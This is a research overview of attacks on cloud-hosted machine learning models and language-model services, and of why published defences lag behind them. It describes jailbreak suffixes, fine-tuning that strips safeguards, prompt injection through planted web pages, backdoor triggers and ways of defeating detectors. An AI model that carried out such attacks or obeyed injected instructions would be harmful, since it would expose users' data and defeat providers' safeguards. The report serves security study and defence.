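# Why defences for cloud-hosted machine learning models lag behind the attacks on them

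## What is a cloud-hosted model, and how can it be attacked?

A cloud-hosted model is a machine learning model that runs on a provider's computers and that others use through an online interface. Researchers call this arrangement machine learning as a service, or MLaaS. The provider (Google, Amazon or OpenAI, for example) owns or licenses the model. A customer, usually a company or a developer, pays to build an application on it, and users send requests through that application. Any of these parties can attack the others, and so can outsiders.

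Firms rent models mostly because of the cost of training their own. In *Fall of Giants*, a study of commercial text services, Pajola and Conti (2021) give the example of a translation system that Google presented in 2016. Training it took 26 million sentences and six days on 96 graphics processors. Few firms that want a translator could repeat that, so they pay by the query instead.

### The path of a request

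An online shop might run its help assistant on a rented language model. When a user types a question, the shop's software combines it with the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), documents it looks up and perhaps the output of other programs, then sends the whole text to the provider. The provider's interface software checks the shop's account, enforces limits on content and request rate, and counts tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. The model then processes the request on shared chips, in a batch with other customers' requests. The provider returns the answer to the shop's software, which shows it to the user or acts on it, for example by issuing a refund.

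*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on language-model services, divides this path into five layers: the supply of the model, the software that runs it, the interface with its meter, the assembly of the input text, and the use of the output. With an ordinary public interface, the provider controls the first three layers and the customer controls the application around them.

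A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour, stay on the provider's machines. The provider selects the training data but has less control over it, because much of it comes from third parties and customers add their own when they adapt a model.

Billing is the part of the service that customers can check least. The provider counts the tokens, and a customer who sees only individual answers cannot tell whether the count is right or whether the promised model produced them. Some models generate long stretches of reasoning that the customer pays for but never sees. According to Zhou and colleagues, these hidden tokens often outnumber the tokens of the answer by more than ten to one. They also cite a mid-2024 audit of nine companies that served Meta's openly published Llama models. At 11 of 31 access points, the answers followed a different statistical distribution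 from those of the published weights. This is not necessarily fraud, since a provider may have compressed the model to save money, but the customer arguably received a different model from the one advertised. Customers who buy through a reseller must also take the reseller's word for which model they are using.

### What customers rent

In the oldest arrangement, outsourced training, the customer supplies the data and sometimes a model design, and the provider does the computing. As a sign of demand, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) reports that one of Amazon's large machines reached its maximum rate of $144 an hour two days before the 2017 submission deadline of the field's largest conference. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compared the early services and found that BigML let customers download their finished models,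 while Amazon and Google kept the models and only answered queries. Google and BigML also let customers charge other people for querying their models, so a company could be both a customer of the platform and, in effect, a provider to strangers.

Customers can use a ready-made prediction interface without supplying any training data. Google's Cloud Vision, for example, labels any image that a customer submits. Perspective, a service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, scores comments for toxicity. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) reports that the New York Times planned to use Perspective for a first pass over all its reader comments. In such a case, the customer pays for accurate scores, but some of its users have good reason to make them inaccurate.

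Fine-tuning interfaces lie between the two. The customer uploads examples, and the provider further trains an existing model on them and hosts the adapted copy. This saves a lot of computing, but it also gives the customer some influence over weights they cannot inspect.

Zhou and colleagues identify three further complications in today's language-model services. Instructions and data arrive in the same stream of text, and no syntax separates them. An attacker can turn the model against its operator by getting it to answer requests the operator has promised it will refuse. Customers also share the running system, including its stores of recently processed text, so one customer's activity can leak information to another through small differences in response time.

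### What the attacks damage

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by whether they violate a model's integrity, privacy or availability. A model has integrity if its outputs serve its intended purpose, privacy if its training data and inner workings stay secret, and availability if people can use it when they need it. For models that generate text or images, NIST adds misuse, where the attacker bypasses the provider's restrictions.

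**Evasion** damages integrity. The attacker alters an input, usually so slightly that a person would hardly notice, to make a trained model get it wrong. For images, researchers often define a slight change by capping the change in every pixel value at some small number ε, so that ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. Text needs other measures because a word has no numerical value to adjust. Pajola and Conti altered English sentences in a way that does not show on a screen, and Google Translate turned a threat to kill into the Italian for "I love you". Of the 12 text services they tested from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, 11 were vulnerable, 8 of them strongly. The weakness was in the step that converts text into numbers before the model processes it, so a service can fail even if its model is sound.

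**Model extraction** exposes the secrets of the provider, or of a customer who sells access to a model. The attacker queries the model and uses the answers to copy its parameters or behaviour. Tramèr and colleagues copied a simple classifier on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree on BigML with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The Amazon classifier was a logistic regression. Such a model with d input features has d + 1 unknown numbers, and each exact confidence score supplies one equation for finding them. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts, so no outsider lost anything. Large language models have far too many parameters to copy completely in this way, but Zhou and colleagues describe an attack that recovered one layer of OpenAI models for less than $20.

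**Membership inference** harms the people whose records were used to train a model. An attacker who already holds a record works out from the model's answers whether it was in the training data. If a model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, membership reveals the diagnosis. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) exploited models' tendency to respond differently to records from their training than to new ones. They built models from shopping records and attacked them with a median accuracy of 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. For language models, Zhou and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which attacks on the general training data did barely better than chance, but they consider the small, repetitive datasets that customers upload for fine-tuning to be at greater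 risk.

In **model inversion**, the attacker uses a model's output to infer something about a hidden input, or about what is typical of a whole class. Shokri and colleagues distinguish it from membership inference, with which it is easily confused. For example, if a medical model has linked a visible trait to a genetic predisposition, anyone who can observe the trait can infer something about a person's genes, even if that person's record was never in the training data. Similar attacks on language-model services have turned embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts in a search database, back into text close to the original wording.

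**Poisoning** means tampering with training so that the model misbehaves. A **backdoor** is a form of poisoning that makes the model misbehave only when a hidden trigger is present. Gu and colleagues acted as a dishonest company training a road-sign classifier for a customer. Their classifier labelled stop signs as speed limits when a particular sticker was on the sign, but lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images, so a customer who tested it on held-back images would accept it. The backdoor persisted after the researchers retrained the network on Swedish signs, with accuracy falling by 25% on average when the trigger appeared. Attackers other than the provider may also be able to poison a model if they can plant material in its training data, e.g., by buying expired web domains to which a public dataset still points.

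A **jailbreak** is a request that gets a language model to break its provider's rules. In one well-known case, researchers used openly available models to generate strings of characters, which they appended to harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed commercial models. In the original tests, they succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% of requests to GPT-4, both long since superseded. Customers can also attack a model through the fine-tuning interface. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

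In a **prompt injection**, the user is typically innocent. Instructions planted in content that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an e-mail, divert it from its task. An assistant asked to summarise a page may instead send private data to whoever wrote the page. On one benchmark, such attacks succeeded in 24% of trials against an assistant built on GPT-4. Some authors also use the term when users themselves override the customer's instructions. Planted content can damage availability too. Decoy problems in retrieved pages have made reasoning models up to 46 times slower without changing their answers, and the customer may have to pay for the extra tokens.

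"Adversarial attack" can mean evasion alone or all of these attacks. *Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud* (2020), a review of research on attacks and defences for hosted models, uses it in roughly the narrower sense, as one of ten attack types that also include backdoors, model extraction and, confusingly, a separate entry for evasion. NIST uses "adversarial machine learning" for the whole family. This report uses the wider sense from here on.

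### How much an outsider can see

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internal workings and can calculate which small change to an input will change the output most, which makes evasion comparatively easy. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's answers. NIST also describes grey-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the model's design but not its weights. When a model is hosted in the cloud, only the provider has white-box access.

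That is a real obstacle, but it can give a "(false) sense of security", as Goodman, Hao and colleagues at a security laboratory of the Chinese technology company Baidu warn in *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (2020). A prediction service sells answers to whatever inputs the buyer chooses, so anyone with an account can submit an image, change it slightly, submit it again and compare the results. Each of these requests may look like ordinary use.

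How quickly such experiments succeed depends on what the interface returns. Scores help an attacker most because they show whether a change has moved the model closer to the desired mistake, even when the top answer stays the same. Labels show only whether the answer has changed. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured the difference on a laboratory image classifier whose answers they restricted to imitate commercial services. Each attack had to make the model report a wrong class chosen at random in advance, with ε set to 0.05.

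| What the attacker sees | A service of this kind in 2018 | Share of images on which the attack worked | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | Clarifai's filter for explicit images | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Score for the top class only | Google Cloud Vision (several top scores) | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | Google Photos (a list of labels) | 90% | 2.7 million |

At the time, Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $22 with full scores, $113 with only the top score and $6,500 with only labels. Hiding the scores made attacks several hundred times more expensive but left most of them possible, although a provider that watches for suspicious queries is more likely to notice an attack that needs millions of them.

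The third grade of access is text only, which most users of language models have. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of individual tokens, which serve the same purpose as a classifier's scores. Text alone carries far more information than a label. For example, a partial refusal gives a user some idea of which wording to try next. In the classification by Zhou and colleagues, an attacker who sees only text can extract system prompts, recover pieces of training data and carry out several kinds of jailbreak.

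### Early demonstrations on commercial services

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can evade a hosted model without access to its internals or its training data. Earlier known attacks needed one or the other, so evasion could still be seen as a laboratory curiosity. The researchers had three companies train classifiers for them, and used only the labels these classifiers returned to train a substitute model on their own machines. They then altered inputs until the substitute misclassified them. The hosted models also misclassified 84.24% of these inputs at MetaMind (an online deep learning service), 96.19% at Amazon and 88.94% at Google. The attack relied on transfer, the tendency of different models trained for the same task to share mistakes. However, the targets were small models in the researchers' own accounts,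 built for tasks such as reading handwritten digits.

Ilyas and colleagues answered that objection by attacking Google Cloud Vision, which was much harder to manipulate because Google had trained it on its own data to sort images into several thousand categories. The service published no list of its labels, and it returned a varying number of scores that did not behave like probabilities. The researchers produced a picture that people would recognise as a group of skiers but that Cloud Vision labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. They allowed twice as much distortion as in their laboratory tests and reported no success rate for the live service, so the result shows that the attack was possible but gives little indication of how often it would work.

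Researchers have fooled Clarifai's services in two ways. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) describes images prepared entirely on other models, with no knowledge of Clarifai's model or training data. Many of them misled the service, though Ilyas and colleagues put the share that produced the intended wrong label at only 18%. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) fooled Clarifai's brand and celebrity recognisers using only the final decision, without scores or a substitute model.

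These results and the systems tested are old, so they don't show how vulnerable current image services are. But some of the weaknesses have lasted. The 2017 attack on Perspective lowered the toxicity scores of abusive comments by slightly changing their wording, and *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) found that the service had not significantly improved since.

### What counts as a defence

A provider can change the model itself. The best-known method is adversarial training, in which the model learns from new attacked inputs generated during training. Providers also train language models to refuse forbidden requests or to prioritise a customer's instructions over text from a web page. Only a party that can alter the model's weights can use these methods.

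Checks on inputs and outputs don't change the model itself. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) found in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* that random specks on an average of 14.25% of an image were enough to change Cloud Vision's labels. A standard noise filter in front of the service mostly restored the original labels. Pajola and Conti proposed an equally simple check on incoming text. For language models, the check is often a second model that classifies requests and answers as acceptable or not. Customers can install many of these checks without the provider's help.

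Limits on the interface reduce what an attacker can learn or try. The provider can round or withhold scores, cap the number of queries, or suspend accounts whose queries look like an attack. Isolation keeps a failure in one part of a system from spreading to the rest. For instance, a customer can design an assistant so that the component that reads untrusted web pages cannot control which tools the assistant uses, and a provider can keep a separate cache for each customer.

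The last kind of defence comes with a proof. A certified image classifier guarantees that no change to an image below a stated size will alter its answer. Differential privacy, a method that adds calculated noise during training, limits what any output can reveal about a single record. Each guarantee covers only the attack it specifies, within the stated limits. For example, a proof about pixel changes doesn't protect the training data, and differential privacy doesn't stop a jailbreak.

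## Do published attacks outnumber published defences?

Published attacks outnumber published defences in most counts, usually with about 1.2 to 2 attack papers for every defence paper, though defences are in the majority in some parts of the field. Much of this variation comes from choices made in counting, such as where to look for papers and what to accept as a defence.

### The 2020 review of cloud services

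*Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud*, by Adnan Qayyum and colleagues, reviews 31 papers on the security of cloud-hosted models: 19 on attacks, 6 on defences and 6 on both. It was, to its authors' knowledge, the first systematic review of the subject. Their search, which ran to June 2020, returned 4,384 records. Removing duplicates and reading titles and abstracts cut these to 384. Of those, 230 failed the inclusion rules, and another 123 did not discuss attacks on, or defences of, a third party's cloud-hosted model.

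In a sample this small, the ratio of attacks to defences depends heavily on how the six mixed papers are counted. Qayyum and colleagues compared the 19 attack papers with all 12 papers that contain a defence, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. Counting the mixed papers on both sides, since they also contain attacks, gives 25 to 12, or 2.1 to 1. Leaving them out of both counts gives 19 to 6, or 3.2 to 1.

The reviewers also wrote that the defences "only mitigate or detect those attacks for which they have been developed". In their view, each defence had resisted a particular attack in a particular setting and would fail against stronger or unseen attacks. Most of the designers had not considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.

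The reviewers reached this verdict by reading the papers. They ran no defence against a new attack, and they acknowledge that they lacked the time to assess the quality of the studies. They did find that designers had mostly tested each defence on the attack they built it for, which leaves open how well it would work against others. The review also contains some examples of failure. Rounding a model's confidence scores hindered two of the extraction attacks by Tramèr and colleagues but had no effect on a third, against regression trees. Another paper describes how to extract a model through an encryption-based protocol for indoor positioning. In two of the mixed papers, the researchers proposed a defence without testing it thoroughly even against their own attack.

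### Whom the defences protect

All six papers devoted purely to defence try to hide the customer's data from the provider. *Confidential machine learning on untrusted platforms*, a survey of such methods, points out that using a public cloud often means trusting the provider completely, and that providers suffer insider attacks and data breaches too. Four of the six papers rely on encryption. With homomorphic encryption, for example, the customer encrypts the data, the provider computes on the encrypted numbers without reading them, and only the customer can decrypt the result. Of the other two papers, one disguises images by shuffling and transforming blocks of them, and the other adds noise to the data that a phone sends to the cloud.

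None of this helps against evasion. If an attacker has altered a picture so that a classifier gets it wrong, encrypting the picture doesn't change that, because the encrypted computation reproduces the ordinary one as closely as possible, including its mistakes. Yet Qayyum and colleagues list two of the six methods as defences against "adversarial attacks" while describing both in terms of privacy.

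Only three of the 12 papers offer protection against altered inputs, and all three are mixed papers that first devise an attack and then propose a defence against it. They propose adding randomness to Google's video analysis, comparing unknown websites with known phishing sites, and changing customers' models to make it harder to identify the shared parent model they were adapted from. Five of the 19 attack papers deal with backdoors or other tampering with training data or reusable models, and the review pairs none of the 12 defences with these attacks.

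One of the 19 papers the review counts as attacks describes what would ordinarily be called a defence, a monitoring system that warns a provider when a user's queries have revealed enough to copy a model. The attack on Google's video service appears in both of the review's tables, so they name 30 different papers, not 31. Seven of these papers protect a service against its users, counting the six mixed papers and the warning system. More than 20 contain an attack, and the ratio of attack papers to these defence papers is above 3 to 1.

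The selection rules also affected the total. Qayyum and colleagues excluded a defence for cloud-connected industrial devices because its designers had simulated everything on one computer, and a defence for speech recognition because the paper did not state which model or service it used. They included the road-sign backdoor of Gu and colleagues, even though Gu's team had played the dishonest training company themselves. The rules weren't simply biased against defences, since they also excluded several attacks on systems outside the cloud. Still, including those two defences would have changed the count from 19 attacks and 12 defences to 19 and 14. The search terms may have mattered more. Eight of them name attacks (e.g., "poisoning", "backdoor" and "model stealing"), while only "secure", "robust" and "defense" refer to protection, so a paper on encrypted prediction that used none of those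 three words was probably harder to find.

### Ratios in the wider literature

Zhang (2026) gives a larger count in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*. Zhang is arguing a case, but an appendix gives enough detail for readers to check the figures.

Zhang took 16 overview papers on AI security and privacy, mostly from leading security conferences, and classified the works they cite by main contribution. A mixed paper went to whichever side dominated, and Zhang left it out if neither did. With duplicates removed, this gave 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 to 1. The individual overviews range very widely around that figure, as this selection shows:

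| Topic of the overview | Attack papers cited | Defence papers cited | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box evasion attacks | 172 | 5 | 34.4 |
| Inferring private data from models | 45 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Membership inference against language models | 43 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Security and privacy of machine learning in general | 40 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Extraction of models that run on users' devices | 30 | 26 | 1.2 |
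| Guardrails against jailbreaks | 35 | 58 | 0.6 |
| Certified robustness | 19 | 162 | 0.1 |
| Differentially private linear models | 0 | 31 | 0.0 |

Overviews of an attack mostly cite attacks, and overviews of a defensive method mostly cite defences, so the overall ratio depends heavily on which overviews exist. With duplicates included, the 16 overviews cite 787 attacks and 563 defences, or 1.4 to 1. The ratio drops to 1.1 to 1 without the overview of black-box attacks and rises to 1.9 to 1 without the one on certified robustness. The direction of the imbalance is more consistent than its size, since 12 of the 16 overviews cite more attacks than defences according to the appendix (11 according to the main text).

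Some labels are also debatable. Zhang classes tools for evading facial recognition as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, but people who use them to avoid surveillance would presumably call them protection. The overview on this topic contributes 48 attack papers.

Zhang's second sample, of surveys, has an average of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper, which looks too high. The text gives the sample size as 21 surveys, but the appendix lists 24, of which 21 give a number of attack papers and 16 give numbers for both attacks and defences. The average covers only 15 of those 16, leaving out a survey on making models forget parts of their training data, which cites 14 attacks and 68 defences. Averaging ratios also favours the attack side, because an attack-heavy survey can have a ratio of 5 while a defence-heavy one can't go below 0. Adding up the papers in all 16 surveys gives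 641 attacks and 442 defences, or 1.45 to 1, although some papers probably appear in more than one survey.

The ratio of attack to defence papers varies widely by venue. The works cited in the 16 overviews include 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers from security venues (2.1 to 1), and 332 attack papers and 297 defence papers from AI venues (1.12 to 1). All four major security conferences have more attack papers than defence papers, with ratios from 1.95 at ACM CCS to 3.5 at USENIX Security. The leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, have slightly more defence papers. Computer vision is the exception within AI, with 4.64 attack papers per defence paper at CVPR and 17 at ECCV.

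Attack papers have outnumbered defence papers in this sample since about 2016, with the widest gap in 2021. The gap narrows after 2022, but overviews take time to write and publish, so the sample has too few recent papers to show whether defences are catching up.

### Language-model services

Zhou and colleagues cover more recent work, up to June 2026. The 120 studies they reviewed, all on language models offered or consumed as services, comprise 52 attacks, 50 defences and 18 measurements or benchmarks. Their initial search found 2,316 records, of which 1,487 remained after they removed duplicates. They assessed 268 in full and kept 91, then found 29 more by following citations and running extra searches on neglected topics.

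The count of 52 to 50 does not show parity in the field. Research on how attackers change a model's behaviour, through jailbreaks, prompt injection, poisoning or malicious fine-tuning, is far larger than research on the other threats, so the reviewers included only a representative part of it. They chose studies that came from leading venues, were widely used in benchmarks, or introduced a new class of attack. On the other topics they aimed for complete coverage. The numbers of behavioural attacks and defences in the collection therefore don't indicate how many exist.

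*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) draws on 932 papers about language-model security from a single database, published between early 2023 and mid-2026. That figure can't show whether published attacks outnumber published defences either, because the database is designed to cover attacks and vulnerabilities, and anyone counting defences in it would find few.

The topics that Zhou and colleagues tried to cover completely are more informative. The coding in their appendix shows 28 attacks and 30 defences on these topics, but 20 of the defences guard against the provider, as the encryption papers in the 2020 review did. Users and other outsiders carry out 25 of the attacks, and 11 defences guard against them, including one that also guards against the provider. In both reviews, many of the defences hide data from the provider or check up on it, while most of the attacks come from others.

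Sorting all 120 studies by attacker makes this easier to see. Studies that consider two kinds of attacker appear twice.

| Attacker | Attack and measurement studies | Defence studies |
|---|---|---|
| User who only sends queries | 45 | 20 |
| Author of planted content, such as a web page | 9 | 10 |
| Provider or reseller | 6 | 20 |
| Observer of shared systems or network traffic | 4 | 1 |
| Customer who fine-tunes the model | 2 | 1 |
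| Supplier of data, models or software | 5 | 0 |

The first two rows contain most of the behavioural studies, so their totals depend on how studies were sampled. The third row is less affected, and there the imbalance is reversed. Researchers have designed 20 defences against a provider that spies or cheats, but only six studies examine what such a provider can do, and only two of those look at how it could misreport what it serves.

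### Threats with few or no defences

None of the 50 defences in the collection deals with attacks on cost and availability, such as decoy problems that slow down reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues ran extra searches for such attacks, including slowdown attacks, so the gap is unlikely to be due to sampling. The security organisations OWASP, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance all list this kind of abuse as a risk. Providers cap request rates and the length of answers, which presumably limits the damage, but none of the 50 papers sets out to show how well these caps work against a deliberate attack.

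The collection also contains no defence against supply-chain attackers, who tamper with the data, models or software that a provider takes from others. Yet one of the studies scanned Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious scripts for loading datasets. The absence of defences is weaker evidence here, because the reviewers count most poisoning and backdoor research as behavioural and therefore only sampled it. They may have missed defences that exist.

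There is a single defence against side channels, which are unintended leaks of information. For example, a customer may get a faster answer when somebody else has recently sent the same text. An audit of 17 commercial providers in late 2024 detected stores of recently processed text at eight of them, seven of which shared their store across users. Network traffic can also leak information. Some assistants sent each token in its own encrypted packet, and the packet's size revealed the token's length. From these lengths, researchers reconstructed 29% of the answers and inferred the topic of 55%.

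The one defence, SafeKV, sorts text by sensitivity and lets customers share only text it classifies as harmless. In its designers' tests, which used open-source software and not a commercial service, it blocked more than 94% of timing attacks on average. Its protection depends on sorting text correctly, and the designers did not test whether an attacker could make it misclassify text.

Customers who suspect that they are getting a cheaper model, or paying for tokens that the model never produced, have four published defences, but three of these work only if the provider cooperates. The fourth is a statistical test that customers can run themselves. It compares a service's answers with those of the published model, so it can confirm a model's identity only when the weights are public, and it can't check a bill.

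Only seven of the 120 studies look at more than one layer of a service, and none examines how protections at different layers work together. For instance, special hardware can hide a customer's text from the provider, but none of the studies tests whether the same text would still leak to other customers through a shared store.

### Where defences are in the majority

In other literatures, published defences can outnumber published attacks. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) identified more than 400 papers on the subject, published over three years in six leading computer vision and machine learning venues. About 74% of those in the machine learning venues dealt with defence, compared with 40% in the vision venues. Most of the work in both groups tested image models, typically in a laboratory with no provider, customer or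 billing.

Zhang's figures, like those of Akhtar and colleagues, show a larger share of defences at machine learning conferences than at vision conferences, but the shares themselves differ. Zhang's ratios imply that defences make up 51% to 55% of the relevant papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and 18% at CVPR. The two studies cover different periods and topics, which may account for part of the difference. Akhtar and colleagues counted what the venues had published, whereas Zhang counted what later overviews had cited. If overviews cite attacks more readily than defences, a count of citations will understate the share of defences.

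Published attacks and defences are nearly equal in number in a neighbouring field, the security of AI systems that control robots and other physical machines. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of that field, lists 58 attack studies and 61 defence studies up to mid-August 2026. Defences outnumbered attacks by 27 to 21 in 2025, but attacks outnumbered defences by 30 to 23 in the first part of 2026.

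### What the counts can show

These figures suggest that AI security researchers have published somewhat more attacks than defences, that the surplus is largest at security and vision conferences, and that for hosted models it grows considerably when defences against the provider are excluded. The counts also help identify neglected subjects, such as attacks that drive up costs.

Paper counts are much less useful for judging how safe a service is. Ten attack papers may describe variants of one weakness, which a single good defence could remove. The counts also omit protections that companies don't publish. There is no correct ratio of attack papers to defence papers, and Zhang does not claim that the numbers should be equal.

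The biggest difficulty is that a defence paper stays in the count after somebody has broken the defence. Akhtar and colleagues found that defence made up 74% of the literature they examined, but they also report that stronger attacks, or merely different conditions, had defeated many of the defences in it.

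## Why does a defence that stops known attacks fail against stronger ones?

An attacker can study a finished defence and look for a way around it. A static test, which runs a defence against a fixed set of existing attacks, leaves out this step. Between 2017 and 2025, researchers retested dozens of published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, and nearly all of the defences failed.

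### What a static test measures

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as an optimisation problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, such as an image, and y is its correct label. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that alter no pixel value by more than ε. The model's weights are θ. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label, and E is the average over the inputs the model is likely to receive.

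In the inner part of the expression, the attacker finds the allowed change to each input that produces the greatest loss. In the outer part, the defender looks for the weights that make the average of these losses as small as possible. If that average is close to zero, hardly any allowed change will fool the model, whether or not anyone has thought of it yet.

A static test replaces the maximum with one fixed attack. If a(x) is the altered input that this attack produces, the test measures E [ L(θ, a(x), y) ]. Since a(x) is only one of the inputs the attacker could choose, this average loss can't be higher than the worst-case loss, but it may be far lower. A static test can therefore show that a defence is weak, but not that it is strong.

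Nobody can calculate a large model's worst-case performance exactly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a few hundred or a few thousand random inputs are enough to estimate average performance, but are a poor way to find rare failures. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion. Attackers don't search at random, so testers have to search for the strongest attack they can, and their result is still only an estimate of the worst case.

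A made-up example shows how much the choice of attack matters. Suppose two teams design their defences when attack 1 is the only one known, and someone invents attack 2 later.

| | Attempts stopped, attack 1 | Attempts stopped, attack 2 | Attempts stopped if the attacker picks the better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 98% | 30% | 30% |
| Defence B | 70% | 65% | 65% |

In the static test, defence A stops 98% of attempts and defence B stops 70%. An attacker who has seen both defences will use attack 2, which gets past A in 70% of attempts and past B in 35%, so B protects better against that attacker. A is the better choice only if attack 2 makes up less than about 44% of all attempts, and the defender cannot control that share.

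An attacker who can try both attacks on every input may do better still, because the attacks may succeed on different inputs. At worst, defence A would stop both attacks on only 28% of inputs, and defence B on 35%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends counting an input as safe only if every attack in the test fails on it.

### Detectors that share the classifier's weakness

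By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label altered images correctly had failed, so several teams tried to detect and reject such images instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors, from seven papers, on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). They first used a strong attack that ignored the detector, and six of the ten did significantly worse against it than their designers had believed they would. They then adapted the attack to each detector, and none withstood it. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on the simpler MNIST images.

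One of the ten detectors, a classifier with an extra class for altered images, caught 98.5% of the unadapted attacks on handwritten digits. The adapted attack succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended model. Such a detector is itself a neural network, so an attacker can fool it in the same way as the classifier, by looking for a change that misleads both at once. The detectors that relied on a neural network of their own were the least effective of the ten.

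Keeping the details of this detector secret barely helped. Carlini and Wagner trained the real defence on one half of the data and gave the attacker the other half to train a copy. Images designed to fool the copy also fooled the real defence 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same kind of attack needed against an undefended model. The attacker knew the type of defence and had similar training data, which won't always be true of someone attacking a commercial service. But they had no access to the defended model's weights, which are the main thing hosting conceals.

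Another detector seemed to work because of a quirk in the data. Its statistical analysis separated altered MNIST digits from genuine ones very clearly, but only because typical attacks altered the edges of the images, which are almost always blank in MNIST. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, so the designers had mistaken a property of one dataset for a property of altered images in general.

The most resilient detector ran the classifier 30 times on each image, with random parts of the network switched off, and rejected an image if the answers varied too much. An adapted attack still beat it 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the attack needed changes about five times as large, but they were still too small for people to see. Carlini and Wagner called it the only defence of the ten that was "not completely broken".

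Combining several weak defences may not produce a strong one. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports tests of such combinations, including one whose parts appeared to complement each other. Against an adaptive attacker, the combinations were not significantly more resilient than their individual parts.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) provides more recent but limited evidence for combining detectors. It reports retests of several prompt-injection detectors that Munirathinam developed. One caught 19 of 20 attacks before they were adapted to it and none afterwards. A second detector also fell to zero, but a combination of detectors caught all 20 of the inputs that had defeated the second one. Because those inputs were not adapted to the combination, this was in effect another static test of it, and a very small one.

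### Hidden gradients

An attacker with white-box access usually relies on the gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each pixel value would affect the loss. The attacker follows it step by step to an image that the model gets wrong. This kind of attack stalls if the gradient is missing, random or misleading, but the images that the model gets wrong still exist, and an attacker may be able to find them another way.

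Athalye and colleagues found this fault in seven of nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference in 2018. They examined every accepted defence that claimed to resist a white-box attacker without offering a proof, so the result doesn't depend on their having picked weak examples. Some of the seven converted the image into a form that has no usable gradient. Others added randomness, or passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. The new attacks defeated six of the defences completely and one partially, while staying within the limits that the designers had set. Four of the results were as follows:

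| Defence | How it treats the image | Accuracy under attack, according to the designers | Accuracy in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Converts each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Removes parts of the image and reconstructs them | Over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more typical one | 46% | 9% |
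| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |

The datasets and attack limits differ from row to row, so the figures don't rank the defences against each other.

The designers of thermometer encoding missed a warning sign in their results. Their white-box attack left the model with 80% accuracy, but images prepared on a different model reduced it to 67%. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, so the white-box attack can't have been working properly. The designers of random resizing considered a stronger attack that allowed for many more of the possible random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind and reduced accuracy to zero.

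A defence that only hides gradients adds little protection to a hosted model, because outsiders never had access to the gradients and black-box attacks need only the model's outputs.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Designers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks of their own. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. They retested 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and got round every one, although almost all had passed an adaptive test by their designers.

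Breaking these defences required no new techniques. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that defeated an earlier one, without considering how their own differed. For example, k-Winners-Take-All deliberately ruins the gradient by setting all but the largest values in each layer of the network to zero, so that even a tiny change to the image makes the output jump. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training, but accuracy fell to 0.16% in the retest.

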